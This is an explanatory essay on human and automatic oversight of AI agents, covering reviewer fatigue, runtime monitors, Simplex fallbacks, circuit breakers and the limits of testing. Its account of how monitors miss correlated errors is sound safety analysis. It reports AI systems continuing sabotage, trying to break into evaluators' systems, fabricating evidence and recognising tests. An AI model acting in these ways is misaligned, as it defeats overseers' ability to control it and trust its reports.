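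Reviewing every action before it happens does not solve the problem of attention. If a system proposes $\lambda$ actions a second and each review takes $t$ seconds, a company needs at least $\lambda t$ reviewers. The wholesaler's program sends one batch a second and a review takes 60 seconds, so the company would need 60 accountants. Suppose one batch in 100,000 contains a serious error. An accountant who reviews 480 batches a day would see an error about once every 208 working days, and would have little reason to keep looking in between.

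The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* describes flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots overlooked problems that the automation had missed, or followed its faulty prompts. Error rates were around 55 per cent even when the pilots could have checked information that would have exposed the mistake. This is a serious problem for the view that a person adds protection whenever she has other sources of information, because those sources help only if she consults them.

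*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users who have to approve one request after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. They also lose practice at the underlying task, and beginners may never learn it. Some of the evidence is indirect, such as developers' accounts of their own boredom and a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. This evidence makes the decline plausible but doesn't measure how fast a supervisor of agents loses skill.

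One reply is to maintain the skill deliberately. Pilots have to fly without the autopilot at regular intervals, and the World Economic Forum's article proposes similar practice for knowledge workers, such as lawyers who now review contracts drafted by AI. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adds breaks, rotation between tasks and a requirement that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. It also suggests planting known errors to see whether the overseer catches them. If the wholesaler planted one bad batch a day for each accountant, errors would no longer be rare, and after 20 days the company could estimate each accountant's miss rate from 20 trials. An accountant who missed five would have a rate of about 25 per cent for errors of that kind. Her miss rate for errors nobody had thought to plant could be much higher.

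Another reply, *The ironies of human factors* (2025), disputes the view that people are the unreliable part. It argues that human variability is indispensable and that few of the field's usual remedies would work without it. This supports keeping people who can adapt when a procedure does not fit, although adaptability does not make them better at noticing a rare fault on a screen.

The loss of skill also matters less for some interventions than for others. Bainbridge counts diagnosis among the skills needed for both shutdown and recovery. But when a pause does little harm, an overseer can stop the system on suspicion alone, while an operator who has to land the aircraft or stabilise the reactor herself needs more than a suspicion to act on.

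### Token approval and blame

A person can be present without exercising any judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic declined to allow the use of its language models in fully autonomous weapons, which escalated a dispute with the US Department of Defense. Opinio Juris' *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line* (2026) objects that such a line seems to rely mainly on the presence of a human who authorises the strike. Armed forces in Gaza and Ukraine use AI systems to inform human decisions about targets, and it is unclear whether the people who approve those targets exercise meaningful judgement. For civilian decisions, European data-protection regulators similarly hold that a company cannot escape the restrictions on purely automated decisions by adding a token review, according to the World Economic Forum's article. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the system and enough knowledge to weigh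 all the relevant data.

Careless approval may also make the system worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes a possible feedback loop in which tired overseers accept any fluent explanation, developers count their approvals as success, and training then favours plans that are easy to skim. The paper presents this as a risk, not as something researchers have observed in a deployed agent.

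A token approver still causes some delay, and her name is on the decision. If the wholesaler made one accountant sign off a batch every second, it could say that a person had approved every payment and discipline her for the yen file, although nobody could have checked the batches properly at that speed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Article 26's requirement that overseers have authority and support helps somewhat, but even an overseer with full authority cannot do 70 seconds of work in 20 seconds.

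Santoro answers that accountability can follow the chain of decisions that produced the system. Everyone who designed, bought, tested or deployed it bears some responsibility, though not all of the same kind. Military law already distinguishes between honest mistakes, negligence and intentional wrongdoing. An engineer who followed established protocols in good faith bears a different kind of responsibility from one who ignored known failure modes. The same is true of a procurement officer who evaluated a system rigorously and one who neglected to.

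US policy supports the same conclusion. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, the US holds that responsibility cannot pass to a machine and stays with commanders, operators and those who design or approve a weapon. The institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) goes further, declaring human approval of every lethal engagement "effectively dead" after the war in Ukraine. It would hold commanders responsible for the program they select and the areas they designate on a map.

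Santoro is right that removing the final approver need not remove responsibility. It is also fairer to blame a commander who had hours to choose an area than an operator who had seconds to veto a strike. But when many people are involved, there may be nobody responsible for the whole system. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the problem of "many hands", which arises because several organisations develop and deploy an agent between them. Each organisation may meet its own standard, yet the combined system can still fail. An organisation could reduce the problem by naming one senior person who accepts the complete system and has the power to refuse it.

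*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) considers a critic who would stop there because policy discussions already count work before deployment as human control. Earlier decisions may be enough for assigning blame, and the wholesaler's finance director can properly answer for the missing currency check. But somebody or something still has to stop the program while it is paying the yen file, and the prospect of a fair inquiry afterwards does not do that.

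### Approving, supervising and restarting

A person can approve each action, supervise the system as a whole, or decide whether to restart it after a stop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes three related roles: a human "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" monitors and intervenes in exceptional cases, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. It recommends combining these roles according to the stakes and reserving individual approval for decisions that are high-value or involve vulnerable people.

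The same work overstates the problem when it calls approval of each action "impossible by construction" for an agent that plans and acts over a long task. The wholesaler could make its program wait for approval and hire 60 accountants to keep up. When there is little time to review an action, approval fails if the action goes ahead unless somebody vetoes it, or if the danger grows while the person thinks, as with an electrical fault.

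Supervising the whole system can limit an ongoing failure and reveal drift over hours or days, but it cannot prevent a harm that takes seconds. The supervisor needs a signal that separates bad behaviour from merely unusual behaviour, and must know beforehand how to stop the system. In 2012, staff at the trading firm Knight Capital watched losses grow and failed to stop them quickly.

The restart decision survives best, because an automatic device can stop the system first. Once the system is in a safe state, the time available depends on what the pause costs and no longer on how fast the failure was. Let $D$ be the cost of pausing for another hour, $H$ the harm from restarting with the fault still present, and $\Delta p$ the amount by which an hour's investigation would reduce the chance of doing so. Waiting is worthwhile when

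$$\Delta p \, H > D.$$

In the earlier example, an hour's pause costs $500 and the error costs $1 million, so another hour is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the error by more than 0.05 percentage points. In that hour, the accountant can ring the supplier, and the finance director can change the rule that let the yen file through. Colleagues have time to object, and whoever orders the restart can fairly be held responsible for it. Diagnosis still requires the skills that Bainbridge feared operators would lose, but an operator with an hour can call someone more experienced. If the stopped system is a hospital's electricity supply, the pause itself does harm, and the operator may have only minutes.

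## The case for automatic monitors

A person can take an hour to decide whether to restart a system only if something has already stopped it, and a fast system has to be stopped by a machine. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that authorised overseers should be able to stop any AI agent safely. They add that automatic systems may need some of this power because they can react faster than people. Unlike an accountant, who gets tired, an automatic monitor also checks the last batch of the day the same way it checked the first.

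A monitor also doesn't have to be as capable as the system it supervises, because checking is often easier than doing. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) gives the example of a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify. A small verified program lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, then checks in one pass that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow but verified program sorts the items instead. The output is always correct, however badly the fast program is written, and it would still be correct if a person replaced the fast program.

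Sorting is an unusually easy case because the check covers everything that matters. For most systems, engineers first have to find out which rules a monitor can enforce.

### Rules that a halting monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider considers the simplest kind of monitor, which observes a program's steps one at a time and terminates the program if its next step would break a rule. Firewalls work this way. The monitor has a record of the steps so far, but no information about later steps or about other runs the program might have had.

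Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a rule that forbids some bad event, such that any violation happens at a definite point in the run and nothing afterwards can repair it. If $P$ is the set of acceptable runs and $\sigma$ is a run outside it, then

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\ \forall \tau:\ \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin P,$$

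where $\sigma[..i]$ is the first $i$ steps of the run and $\tau$ is any way of continuing it.

"Never pay one supplier more than $50,000 in a day" is a safety property. The monitor needs only one number for each supplier, the total paid so far that day. Suppose that total is $46,000 and the program proposes a payment of $3,000. The new total would be $49,000, so the payment goes through. The program then proposes another $2,000, which would bring the total to $51,000, so the monitor halts it before the money leaves.

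"The program eventually answers every request" is not a safety property, because there is no step at which a monitor could establish a violation. If a supplier asks on Monday about a missing payment and has heard nothing by Friday, or even a year later, the program may still answer. Halting the program would also guarantee that the supplier never gets an answer.

A deadline such as "answer within 48 hours" is a safety property, since it is violated at a definite moment, but Schneider points out that a monitor cannot enforce it by halting the program, because the clock keeps running. A monitor could enforce "answer before making ten more payments", because a halted program makes no more payments, but the supplier would still get no answer. In Schneider's example, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except deliver the service, but it can't make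 the seller deliver. Halting therefore protects people from harmful actions much better than from harmful inaction.

Monitors cannot check some rules because those rules compare different possible runs. Whether a program's messages leak a secret, for example, depends on what it would have sent if the secret had been different, and a single run does not show this. Designers can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as Schneider's example, "send nothing after reading a confidential file". The monitor for this rule has two states, before and after the first such reading, and it blocks every message in the second. This prevents some leaks but also blocks harmless messages. A rule that forbids every action would prevent all violations but make the program useless.

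The proof also assumes that the monitor can stop the program, that the program cannot tamper with the monitor, and that every relevant step passes through it. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some obscure, and that the designer has to include them all in the definition of "send". If the wholesaler's program can also pay suppliers through a second bank, the daily limit covers those payments only if the designer included them in the definition of a payment.

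### Holding an action back

A monitor can enforce more policies if it can delay actions. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker analyse "edit automata", monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others. Suppose the wholesaler requires a ledger entry after every payment. A halting monitor can't enforce this, because the entry is always missing just after a payment but may still come. An edit automaton intercepts the payment, returns a success message to the program and waits. When the program writes the ledger entry, the monitor releases both. If the program never writes the entry, the monitor doesn't send the payment. Databases handle transactions in much the same way.

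The technique works for rules that allow an endless run exactly when the run so far satisfies the rule at infinitely many points. At each of those points, the monitor can release what it has held. Ligatti and colleagues show that the technique fails when obligations overlap. If a new request always arrives before the program has answered the previous one, some request is always outstanding, and the monitor would hold everything back for ever. Even this stronger monitor therefore cannot enforce the rule "the program eventually answers every request" when requests keep overlapping.

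The monitor also has to be able to simulate an action convincingly without carrying it out. It can't do this for an email when the program's next step depends on the reply, because no reply will come until the email is sent. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this limit to AI agents whose actions take effect at once. A gate that must allow or block each payment on the spot cannot enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". It can't take back a payment it has allowed if no confirmation follows, and blocking the payment would also stop runs in which the confirmation would have come. The wholesaler's bank holds each payment for 20 seconds, which lets a monitor enforce some of what such a gate cannot, because it can cancel any payment that has no ledger entry by then.

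### The Simplex architecture

An aircraft in flight needs something to keep flying it, so halting or delay is of little use. Sha's paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001) describes the Simplex architecture for such cases. It has an advanced but unverified controller, a simple verified one, and a switch that selects which of them is in command. Crenshaw's dissertation (2008), which Sha supervised, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

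Engineers first work out the set $R$ of states from which the simple controller can provably bring the system back to safety. During operation, the advanced controller proposes a command $u$ while the system is in state $x$. The switch then calculates which states could follow and lets the command through only if

$$\text{next}(x,u) \subseteq R.$$

According to Sha, the switch rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts the rest without having to determine whether they are good. When it rejects a command, the simple controller takes over while recovery is still possible.

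A robot driving towards a wall at its top speed of 2 metres a second, and able to brake at 2 metres per second squared, needs $v^2/2a = 1$ metre to stop. If the switch checks ten times a second, the robot covers 0.2 metres between checks, so the simple controller has to start braking at the first check that finds the wall less than 1.2 metres away. At 1.1 metres the robot could still stop, but by the next check it would be 0.9 metres from the wall, which is too close.

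Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, built a Simplex system for mobile robots whose switch took 0.028 milliseconds to decide on average and 4.13 in the worst case. The system kept the robot safe when they deliberately introduced faults. The size of $R$, rather than the speed of the switch, limits the advanced controller. If engineers can prove only that the robot brakes at 1 metre per second squared, the switch has to intervene at 2.2 metres, even though the robot may be able to stop in 1 metre. Their system therefore recalculates $R$ for the current conditions and chooses among several safe controllers, which gives the advanced controller more freedom.

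The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. Its normal controller runs new, complex software, while its secondary controller uses control laws that Boeing developed for the older 747, which engineers had understood for over 25 years when Sha described the design. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions where the secondary one could stabilize it.

Simplex works only if the switch can measure some sign of the danger while recovery is still possible, and the simple controller can reach a safe state from that point. Suppose the floor is wet and the robot brakes at only 1 metre per second squared. The switch measures distance accurately but doesn't measure the floor's condition, so it still assumes 2. It intervenes at about 1.2 metres, as designed, and the robot hits the wall at more than half its top speed.

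Both requirements are harder to meet for an AI agent that works with language and software. It helps that, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out, the simple controller only has to keep the system safe or return it to safety, not do the advanced controller's job. For the payment program, holding all payments would often be enough. But an agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database may leave the records unusable, and restoring the old version works only if somebody kept a copy.

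A warning sign is often harder to find than a fallback. The robot's distance from the wall can be measured, but there is no similar measure of how close an agent is to deleting the wrong customer's records. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes adapting methods like Simplex to these agents as an open problem, because the agents fail through faulty reasoning rather than broken hardware or explicit errors of logic. The prospects are better in fields that already have trusted algorithms. *GURU* (2026), a design for teams of AI agents in critical engineering work, puts a rules engine between the agents and a verified tier of validated tools, such as solvers and collision-avoidance software.

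### Breakers and delays for groups of agents

When many agents deal with one another, an error can spread among them before anyone notices. Tomašev and colleagues imagine economies in which AI agents buy services from each other, and propose circuit breakers modelled on those in financial markets. The triggers would include a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group seizing an unusual share of resources, and the rate at which agents create new tools. Responses would be tiered, from raising transaction costs or limiting the request rate for particular agents or parts of the market to pausing all non-essential activity. Any halt would automatically refer the anomaly for analysis, and full operation would resume only after somebody had classified it and, if necessary, contained it.

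These triggers would be better at detecting a cascade than a quiet error. A hundred agents reacting to each other's mistakes would probably produce a burst of transactions, whereas the yen file changed the size of the payments but not their number. A Christmas rush could also set off a false alarm. The tiers help because the lower ones can have more sensitive thresholds, since a false alarm that slows a few agents for a minute does far less harm than one that halts the whole market.

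The safe state is more complicated when agents delegate tasks. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) of the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, describe a failure in which somebody terminates a supervising agent but the agents it started keep running. Tomašev and colleagues would have the system track every delegated task so that a stop reaches all of them. Another approach gives each agent its own monitor. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes a distributed version of Simplex in which the safety of the whole system follows from how the local guarantees interact. This works if engineers can prove that the local guarantees make the whole system safe, as they might for vehicles that keep their distance from one another. But Reid and colleagues warn that individually safe agents can still fail as a group.

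Their framework, prepared for Australia's industry department, also includes a cancellation window, during which a person or company can withdraw from an agent's commitment before it becomes binding. This gives a monitor the power that Ligatti and colleagues found useful, because an otherwise irreversible action stays reversible for a while. If two purchasing agents agree on a price and each company has ten minutes to cancel, a slow check, or even a person, may be enough. Without a window, an organisation can't withdraw from a commitment to another on its own, and any remedy has to wait for people or courts to act.

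Someone also needs the authority to impose a breaker or a delay. A company that runs all the agents can do so itself, and several companies can agree on shared rules. But according to Reid and colleagues, no central party has the standing to enforce a shutdown on the open internet. Competition also discourages voluntary delays. Tomašev and colleagues think agents with rigorous checks may lose business to faster and cheaper ones, and they propose that the market reward certified safety. Neither work tests the controls it proposes, and Tomašev and colleagues are writing mainly about a future network of agents rather than today's.

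### Fixed rules and learned monitors

A breaker can count transactions without judgement, but applying many other rules requires it. Ray describes an assistant that sends emails and transfers money for its user. A program can check "transfer no more than this sum to one recipient in a day" exactly. It can't check "never email personal data to anyone who is not on the approved list" as exactly, because there is no simple test for whether a text contains personal data. Designers can either write a list of patterns to look for, such as account numbers and dates of birth, or train a model to judge.

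The list catches only what its author thought of and managed to express. AI may help with expressing it. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl and Maisel (2026) had language models translate written policies into formal rules, with one role drafting the rules and another criticising them. On a medical benchmark, these rules covered substantially more of the written policy than earlier researchers' hand-coded rules. Formal rules can also cover a whole run. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a monitor for requirements such as "take this action only after that check". But better translation can't add a case that the written policy left out, and the wholesaler had no policy about yen.

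Rules about single steps also leave a gap, because an agent can take a series of permitted actions and still do the wrong thing overall. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), runtime monitors are the most practical current method for enforcing safety on agents, but their guarantees reach only one step or a few steps ahead.

A learned monitor can judge cases that nobody listed. Like the accountant, it might flag $300,000 as a strange price for cardboard boxes. But it also produces misses and false alarms, and reducing one increases the other, as in the white-van example. Ray had 23 models judge 132 short task descriptions, 97 of them legitimate and 35 harmful. He set one model, Gemma-2-9B, to miss no more than 10 per cent of the harmful tasks. It missed about 1 per cent but blocked 78 per cent of the legitimate ones. When the limit was 5 per cent, every model blocked every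 task. Part of the reason is that 35 harmful examples are too few to certify a low miss rate without a very cautious threshold.

Ray also tested an agent with and without a monitor. Without one, the agent carried out harmful instructions from outside sources in 45 of 949 runs. A strict monitor reduced this to 4, but it blocked 78 per cent of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25 to 18 per cent. A more lenient monitor blocked 12 per cent of calls and left 30 harmful runs, a reduction that could be due to chance. The models were small, so these figures are a poor guide to how well the best current monitors perform.

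Small miss rates add up over a long task. If a share $q$ of an agent's actions is dangerous, the monitor misses a share $\beta$ of those, and errors are independent, the chance that at least one dangerous action gets through in $H$ steps is

$$1-(1-q\beta)^H.$$

If 1 per cent of actions are dangerous and the monitor misses 10 per cent of those, the chance that at least one gets through in 100 steps is about 9.5 per cent. The real figure may differ, because an agent that is blocked may try something else. Ray ran 389 of his tasks both with and without the strict monitor, and 34 harmful outcomes occurred only without it, while 5 occurred only with it. A miss rate measured on recorded actions therefore does not determine how well a monitor will work once it starts blocking actions.

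### Shared blind spots

Adding a second monitor to back up a fallible one, or relying on a monitor to catch an agent's errors, works only if the two systems make different mistakes. Tomašev and colleagues likewise say that their layers of defence would be robust if the layers' failures were largely uncorrelated. The nuclear industry has faced this problem in its digital controls. According to *GURU*, the industry's main worry about several safeguards failing at once is a software fault shared by identical copies, and the established defence is to use different designs.

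Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they wrongly accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of false claims and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, both accept a share

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Suppose the wholesaler receives 1,000 false invoices. The paying agent would accept 10 per cent of them, and the monitor would accept 5 per cent. If their errors were independent, 5 false invoices would get past both. If the monitor made only mistakes that the agent also made, 50 would get past both, so the monitor would miss half of the 100 false invoices that the agent accepted.

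Different models often make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, so the problem may grow as people rely more on AI monitors.

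Using a model from another developer as the monitor helps less than one might hope. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families on true and false claims, using classifiers that read the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type of classifier, it rose slightly. The formula explains why, since that share also depends on each model's own error rate. The same drop in correlation would reduce the false invoices that get past both checks in the wholesaler's case from about 29 to 22. Halving the monitor's error rate, with the correlation still at 0.36, would reduce them to about 19.

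Reid and colleagues describe a mixed group of agents failing together. In the 2025 AI Village experiment, four agents, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic, had to organise an event. One invented a list of 93 contacts. Another, asked to look the list up, created an empty file with a suitable name, and the agents then took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them there wasn't one.

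Using different models gives little protection when they all rely on the same bad evidence, as they would if they read only the yen file. A simple program that compared each payment with the original purchase order would have caught the error, because the order gives the agreed price in dollars.

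## Which failures appear only once a system is running

The wholesaler had the purchase order that would have exposed the yen error on file before the program sent any payments, so the error was preventable even though it came to light in operation. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) argues that the most serious risks of advanced AI often don't emerge until after deployment. That is a good reason to keep watching, but a risk that emerges late might still have been found earlier. It makes sense to reserve the phrase "only at runtime" for failures where the deciding fact did not exist or could not have been known before deployment.

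Constraints set before deployment can help even with failures that nobody foresaw. If the wholesaler keeps no more than $200,000 in the account that the program pays from, no error can send out more than that until somebody tops the account up. The limit caps losses from currency mistakes, fraud and faulty code alike, though it detects none of them. Other constraints may prevent a failure entirely or have no effect on it.

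### The gap between tests and use

Two large reviews from early 2026 treat tests as an incomplete guide to how AI systems behave in use. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers for *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March as NIST AI 800-4. They consider testing before release valuable, but note that it mostly takes place in controlled environments that can't reproduce the variety of real use. The most common tests also don't measure the larger system of tools, servers and filters that the model is usually part of.

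AI models can also respond differently to the same input. Suppose a certain invoice makes the payment program fail once in every 50 attempts. A tester who tries it once has a 98 per cent chance of seeing the program succeed, and may then mark the invoice as passed.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis prepared with help from more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before deployment do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be. Test scores often overstate usefulness because real tasks are more complicated. They can also understate danger because models now more commonly tell tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

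Neither review estimates how many failures tests miss. Rao and colleagues collected the difficulties that practitioners reported, and Bengio and colleagues summarised research published before December 2025. For rare failures, however, one can calculate how much a test that finds no failures can rule out.

### Failures too rare for the test sample

Suppose a developer runs $n$ test sessions. Each has the same probability $p$ of ending in a serious failure, and the result of one session has no effect on the others. The chance that all of them are clean is $(1-p)^n$. By the usual convention, a clean result rules out any value of $p$ that would have given it less than a 5 per cent chance. The largest value that it does not rule out satisfies

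$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a system completes 10,000 test sessions without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If the system then handles a million sessions a day, the test result is compatible with up to about 300 failures a day, though the true number may be zero. To support a claim of at most one failure a day, the developer would need three million test sessions without a failure.

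Users are likely to encounter a rare fault before testers do. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 sessions, 10,000 test sessions have less than a 10 per cent chance of revealing it. After deployment, at a million sessions a day, it will occur about ten times a day.

In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported on whether models would continue an attempt at sabotage. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview actively did so 7 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. A zero is more reassuring when it comes from more trials. If a test had 300 independent cases, a zero would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 1 per cent. AISI advised caution, partly because its tests cover only some of the ways a model could misbehave.

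The rule assumes that test sessions are independent and resemble real use, and both assumptions can easily fail. If a developer produces 10,000 sessions by slightly varying 100 scenarios, they may provide little more evidence than 100 independent sessions, and the bound rises from 0.03 per cent to as much as 3 per cent.

A rare fault often first appears at runtime, but it is present earlier, so a larger test or a mathematical proof could in principle find it before deployment. A constraint prevents the harm if it blocks an action that the system never needs to take. For example, the payment program has no reason to change a supplier's bank details, so the wholesaler can deny it that power without knowing which fault might lead it to try. The program does have to make payments, but the account balance limits the loss from those.

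### A different version or setting

Test results apply to the version the developer tested. Suppose the wholesaler runs its program on two servers, and a technician installs the new version, with the batch limit, on only one of them. Half the payments then go out without the check the finance director approved. Knight Capital's 2012 losses began with this kind of mismatch. The problem also arises when a company buys AI from a supplier that keeps changing it. NIST workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that they struggled to keep up with suppliers' rapid releases and to check new features before using them.

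A startup check can prevent this failure by comparing the installed version with the approved one before the program sends its first payment, and blocking the program from running if the two differ. A company that buys AI can ask its supplier for a version that won't change, and test any replacement before switching.

The system's surroundings can also differ from what its operators believe. Anthropic reported four incidents in which a misconfiguration connected its AI model, Claude, to the open internet during cybersecurity tests, although the instructions described a simulation without internet access. The company later searched its records for similar cases, first scanning for signs of internet access and then having Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

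Incidents this rare on average can be much more common in one setting. All four occurred in tests that the same outside partner had built. A tester could have found the mistake before the first run by trying to open a web page from inside the test environment.

AISI took both kinds of measures after a comparable incident in its own testing. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it tightened controls on internet access, added monitoring during tests, and reassessed its test design. The access controls can keep an agent away from real systems even if nobody has predicted what it would do there. The monitoring gives staff a chance to notice when the controls are not working properly.

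### Changed conditions

A system can also start to fail when neither the system nor its configuration has changed. Suppose the payment program makes an error on one domestic invoice in 100,000 and on one foreign invoice in 100. During testing, one invoice in 1,000 is foreign. The average error rate is

$$0.999 \times 0.00001 + 0.001 \times 0.01 \approx 0.00002,$$

so a test on 10,000 invoices has about an 82 per cent chance of being clean. In May the wholesaler begins to buy heavily from abroad, and one invoice in ten is now foreign. The rate becomes

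$$0.9 \times 0.00001 + 0.1 \times 0.01 \approx 0.001,$$

which is about 50 times higher. At a million invoices a day, the program would make about 1,000 errors, more than three times the bound that the clean test seemed to guarantee. There was nothing wrong with the arithmetic of the rule of three, but the test no longer resembled use.

The wholesaler decided to buy abroad after the tests took place, so that change could be discovered only once the program was running. But the program was already weak on foreign invoices, and a separate test of 1,000 of them would almost certainly have revealed this. The wholesaler could then have required a person to approve every foreign invoice, which would prevent most of the errors whenever the mix of invoices changed. However, somebody would first have to realize that country of origin matters, and the next change might be in the format of the invoices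 or the way suppliers describe their goods.

A runtime monitor can watch for such changes in two ways. It can compare incoming invoices with those from the test, which shows quickly that conditions have changed but not whether the program is making more mistakes. Or it can measure mistakes directly, which requires knowing the correct answers. Rao and colleagues report that in live use these answers are often late, costly or missing. If the wholesaler learns of a wrong payment only when a supplier complains a month later, the program will have run for a month in the new conditions.

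### Systems that interact

Two systems that are acceptable separately may do harm together. Suppose that every morning the wholesaler's pricing program sets its price for a box of tape 1 per cent below a rival's. The rival keeps no tape in stock and buys it from the wholesaler whenever a customer orders some, so every evening its own program sets a price 25 per cent above the wholesaler's. Each rule is reasonable on its own, but together they multiply the wholesaler's price by $0.99 \times 1.25 = 1.2375$ every day, so a $20 box would cost about $168 after ten days.

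Testing against last year's prices would not have revealed this, because recorded prices don't react to the program. The wholesaler would have needed to test its program against the rival's, or at least to know the rival's rule. If the rival keeps its rule secret, or adopts it only after the wholesaler's program is in use, the wholesaler can discover the failure only at runtime. Somebody with access to both rules could have predicted it with simple arithmetic. Reactions among many separate participants also contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010 and the Iberian blackout of 2025.

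A ceiling of $30 on the price of tape would limit the damage even if nobody discovered the loop, and it would also stop a climb caused by something else. But if the real cost of tape rose above $30, the wholesaler would sell at a loss until somebody raised the ceiling.

Systems can also fail together without influencing each other. Bengio and colleagues point out that a small number of AI models support applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, so a fault in one model can appear in many places at once. A hospital and a bank can each test their own application thoroughly without learning that both depend on the same model. A regulator could ask suppliers for this information before deployment. Limits on each application still reduce the damage, but they don't replace a service that many organisations lose on the same day.

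### Wrong specifications and live instructions

Sometimes a system follows its specification and the specification is wrong. In July 2026 AISI described a cybersecurity test that its staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model kept looking for other ways to succeed and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. This triggered a security alert, and the model did no damage. Checking beforehand that the task had a solution would have removed the cause, but the alert worked even though nobody knew about the mistake.

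Some wrong specifications cause less conspicuous failures. Suppose the wholesaler's finance department wrongly believes that a supplier's prices exclude delivery. The program adds a 3 per cent delivery charge to every payment. The automatic check is set to allow this charge, and the payments stay within every limit. The ex ante constraint neither prevents the failure nor limits its damage, because the program and the check contain the same mistake. This isn't a runtime-only failure either, because an auditor who read the true terms in the contract would find the mistake whether or not the program was running.

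The right way to carry out a live instruction may depend on a fact that didn't exist when the system was tested. Suppose an employee tells an AI agent to delete the company's test records. That morning, while the main database was down for an hour, a colleague stored 40 genuine orders in the same folder as the test records. The employee doesn't know this, and deleting everything in the folder would now be the wrong way to carry out the instruction. No test before deployment could have covered those particular orders. AI agents also sometimes go beyond what their users meant, which raises a similar question about what an instruction permits.

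A constraint set in advance could prevent the loss by forbidding the agent to delete anything, but then the agent could not do the job. It is usually better to limit the damage. If the system keeps deleted records for 30 days, the colleague can restore the orders as soon as she notices they are gone. The rule's designers do not have to predict which deletion will be a mistake. A monitor could do more by noticing that 40 of the records have real customers' names, but only if it had access to the records and a reason to look.

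### Adversaries who adapt

Ordinary tests on random inputs estimate a system's average chance of failure, while an adversary looks for the inputs most likely to make it fail. Suppose one possible invoice in a million leads the payment program to pay a false claim. A test on 10,000 random invoices has a 99 per cent chance of missing the fault. A fraudster who discovers the right kind of invoice can send it every day and sell the method to others.

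We can therefore learn very little about deliberate attacks from the rule of three. Developers try to find attacks before release by red-teaming, and some also run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses. These efforts can find attacks that somebody is able to think of at the time, but not those that rely on tools or information that don't exist yet. An adversary can also wait to see how the defence works in practice. Even if a weakness was present before deployment, the method of exploiting it and the decision to do so may come only afterwards.

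A constraint that removes something an attacker needs can prevent an attack even if nobody knows how the attack would work. If the payment program can pay only suppliers on a list it cannot change, no invoice will make it pay anyone else. An attacker could still try to get a listed supplier overpaid, perhaps with that supplier's help. The wholesaler then has to rely on the account balance to cap the loss, or on a monitor that somebody updates when new kinds of fraud appear.

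### Evaluation awareness

A test is meant to predict behaviour in use, but some systems may behave differently because of the test. Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition that it is probably being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, in 96 per cent of runs in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

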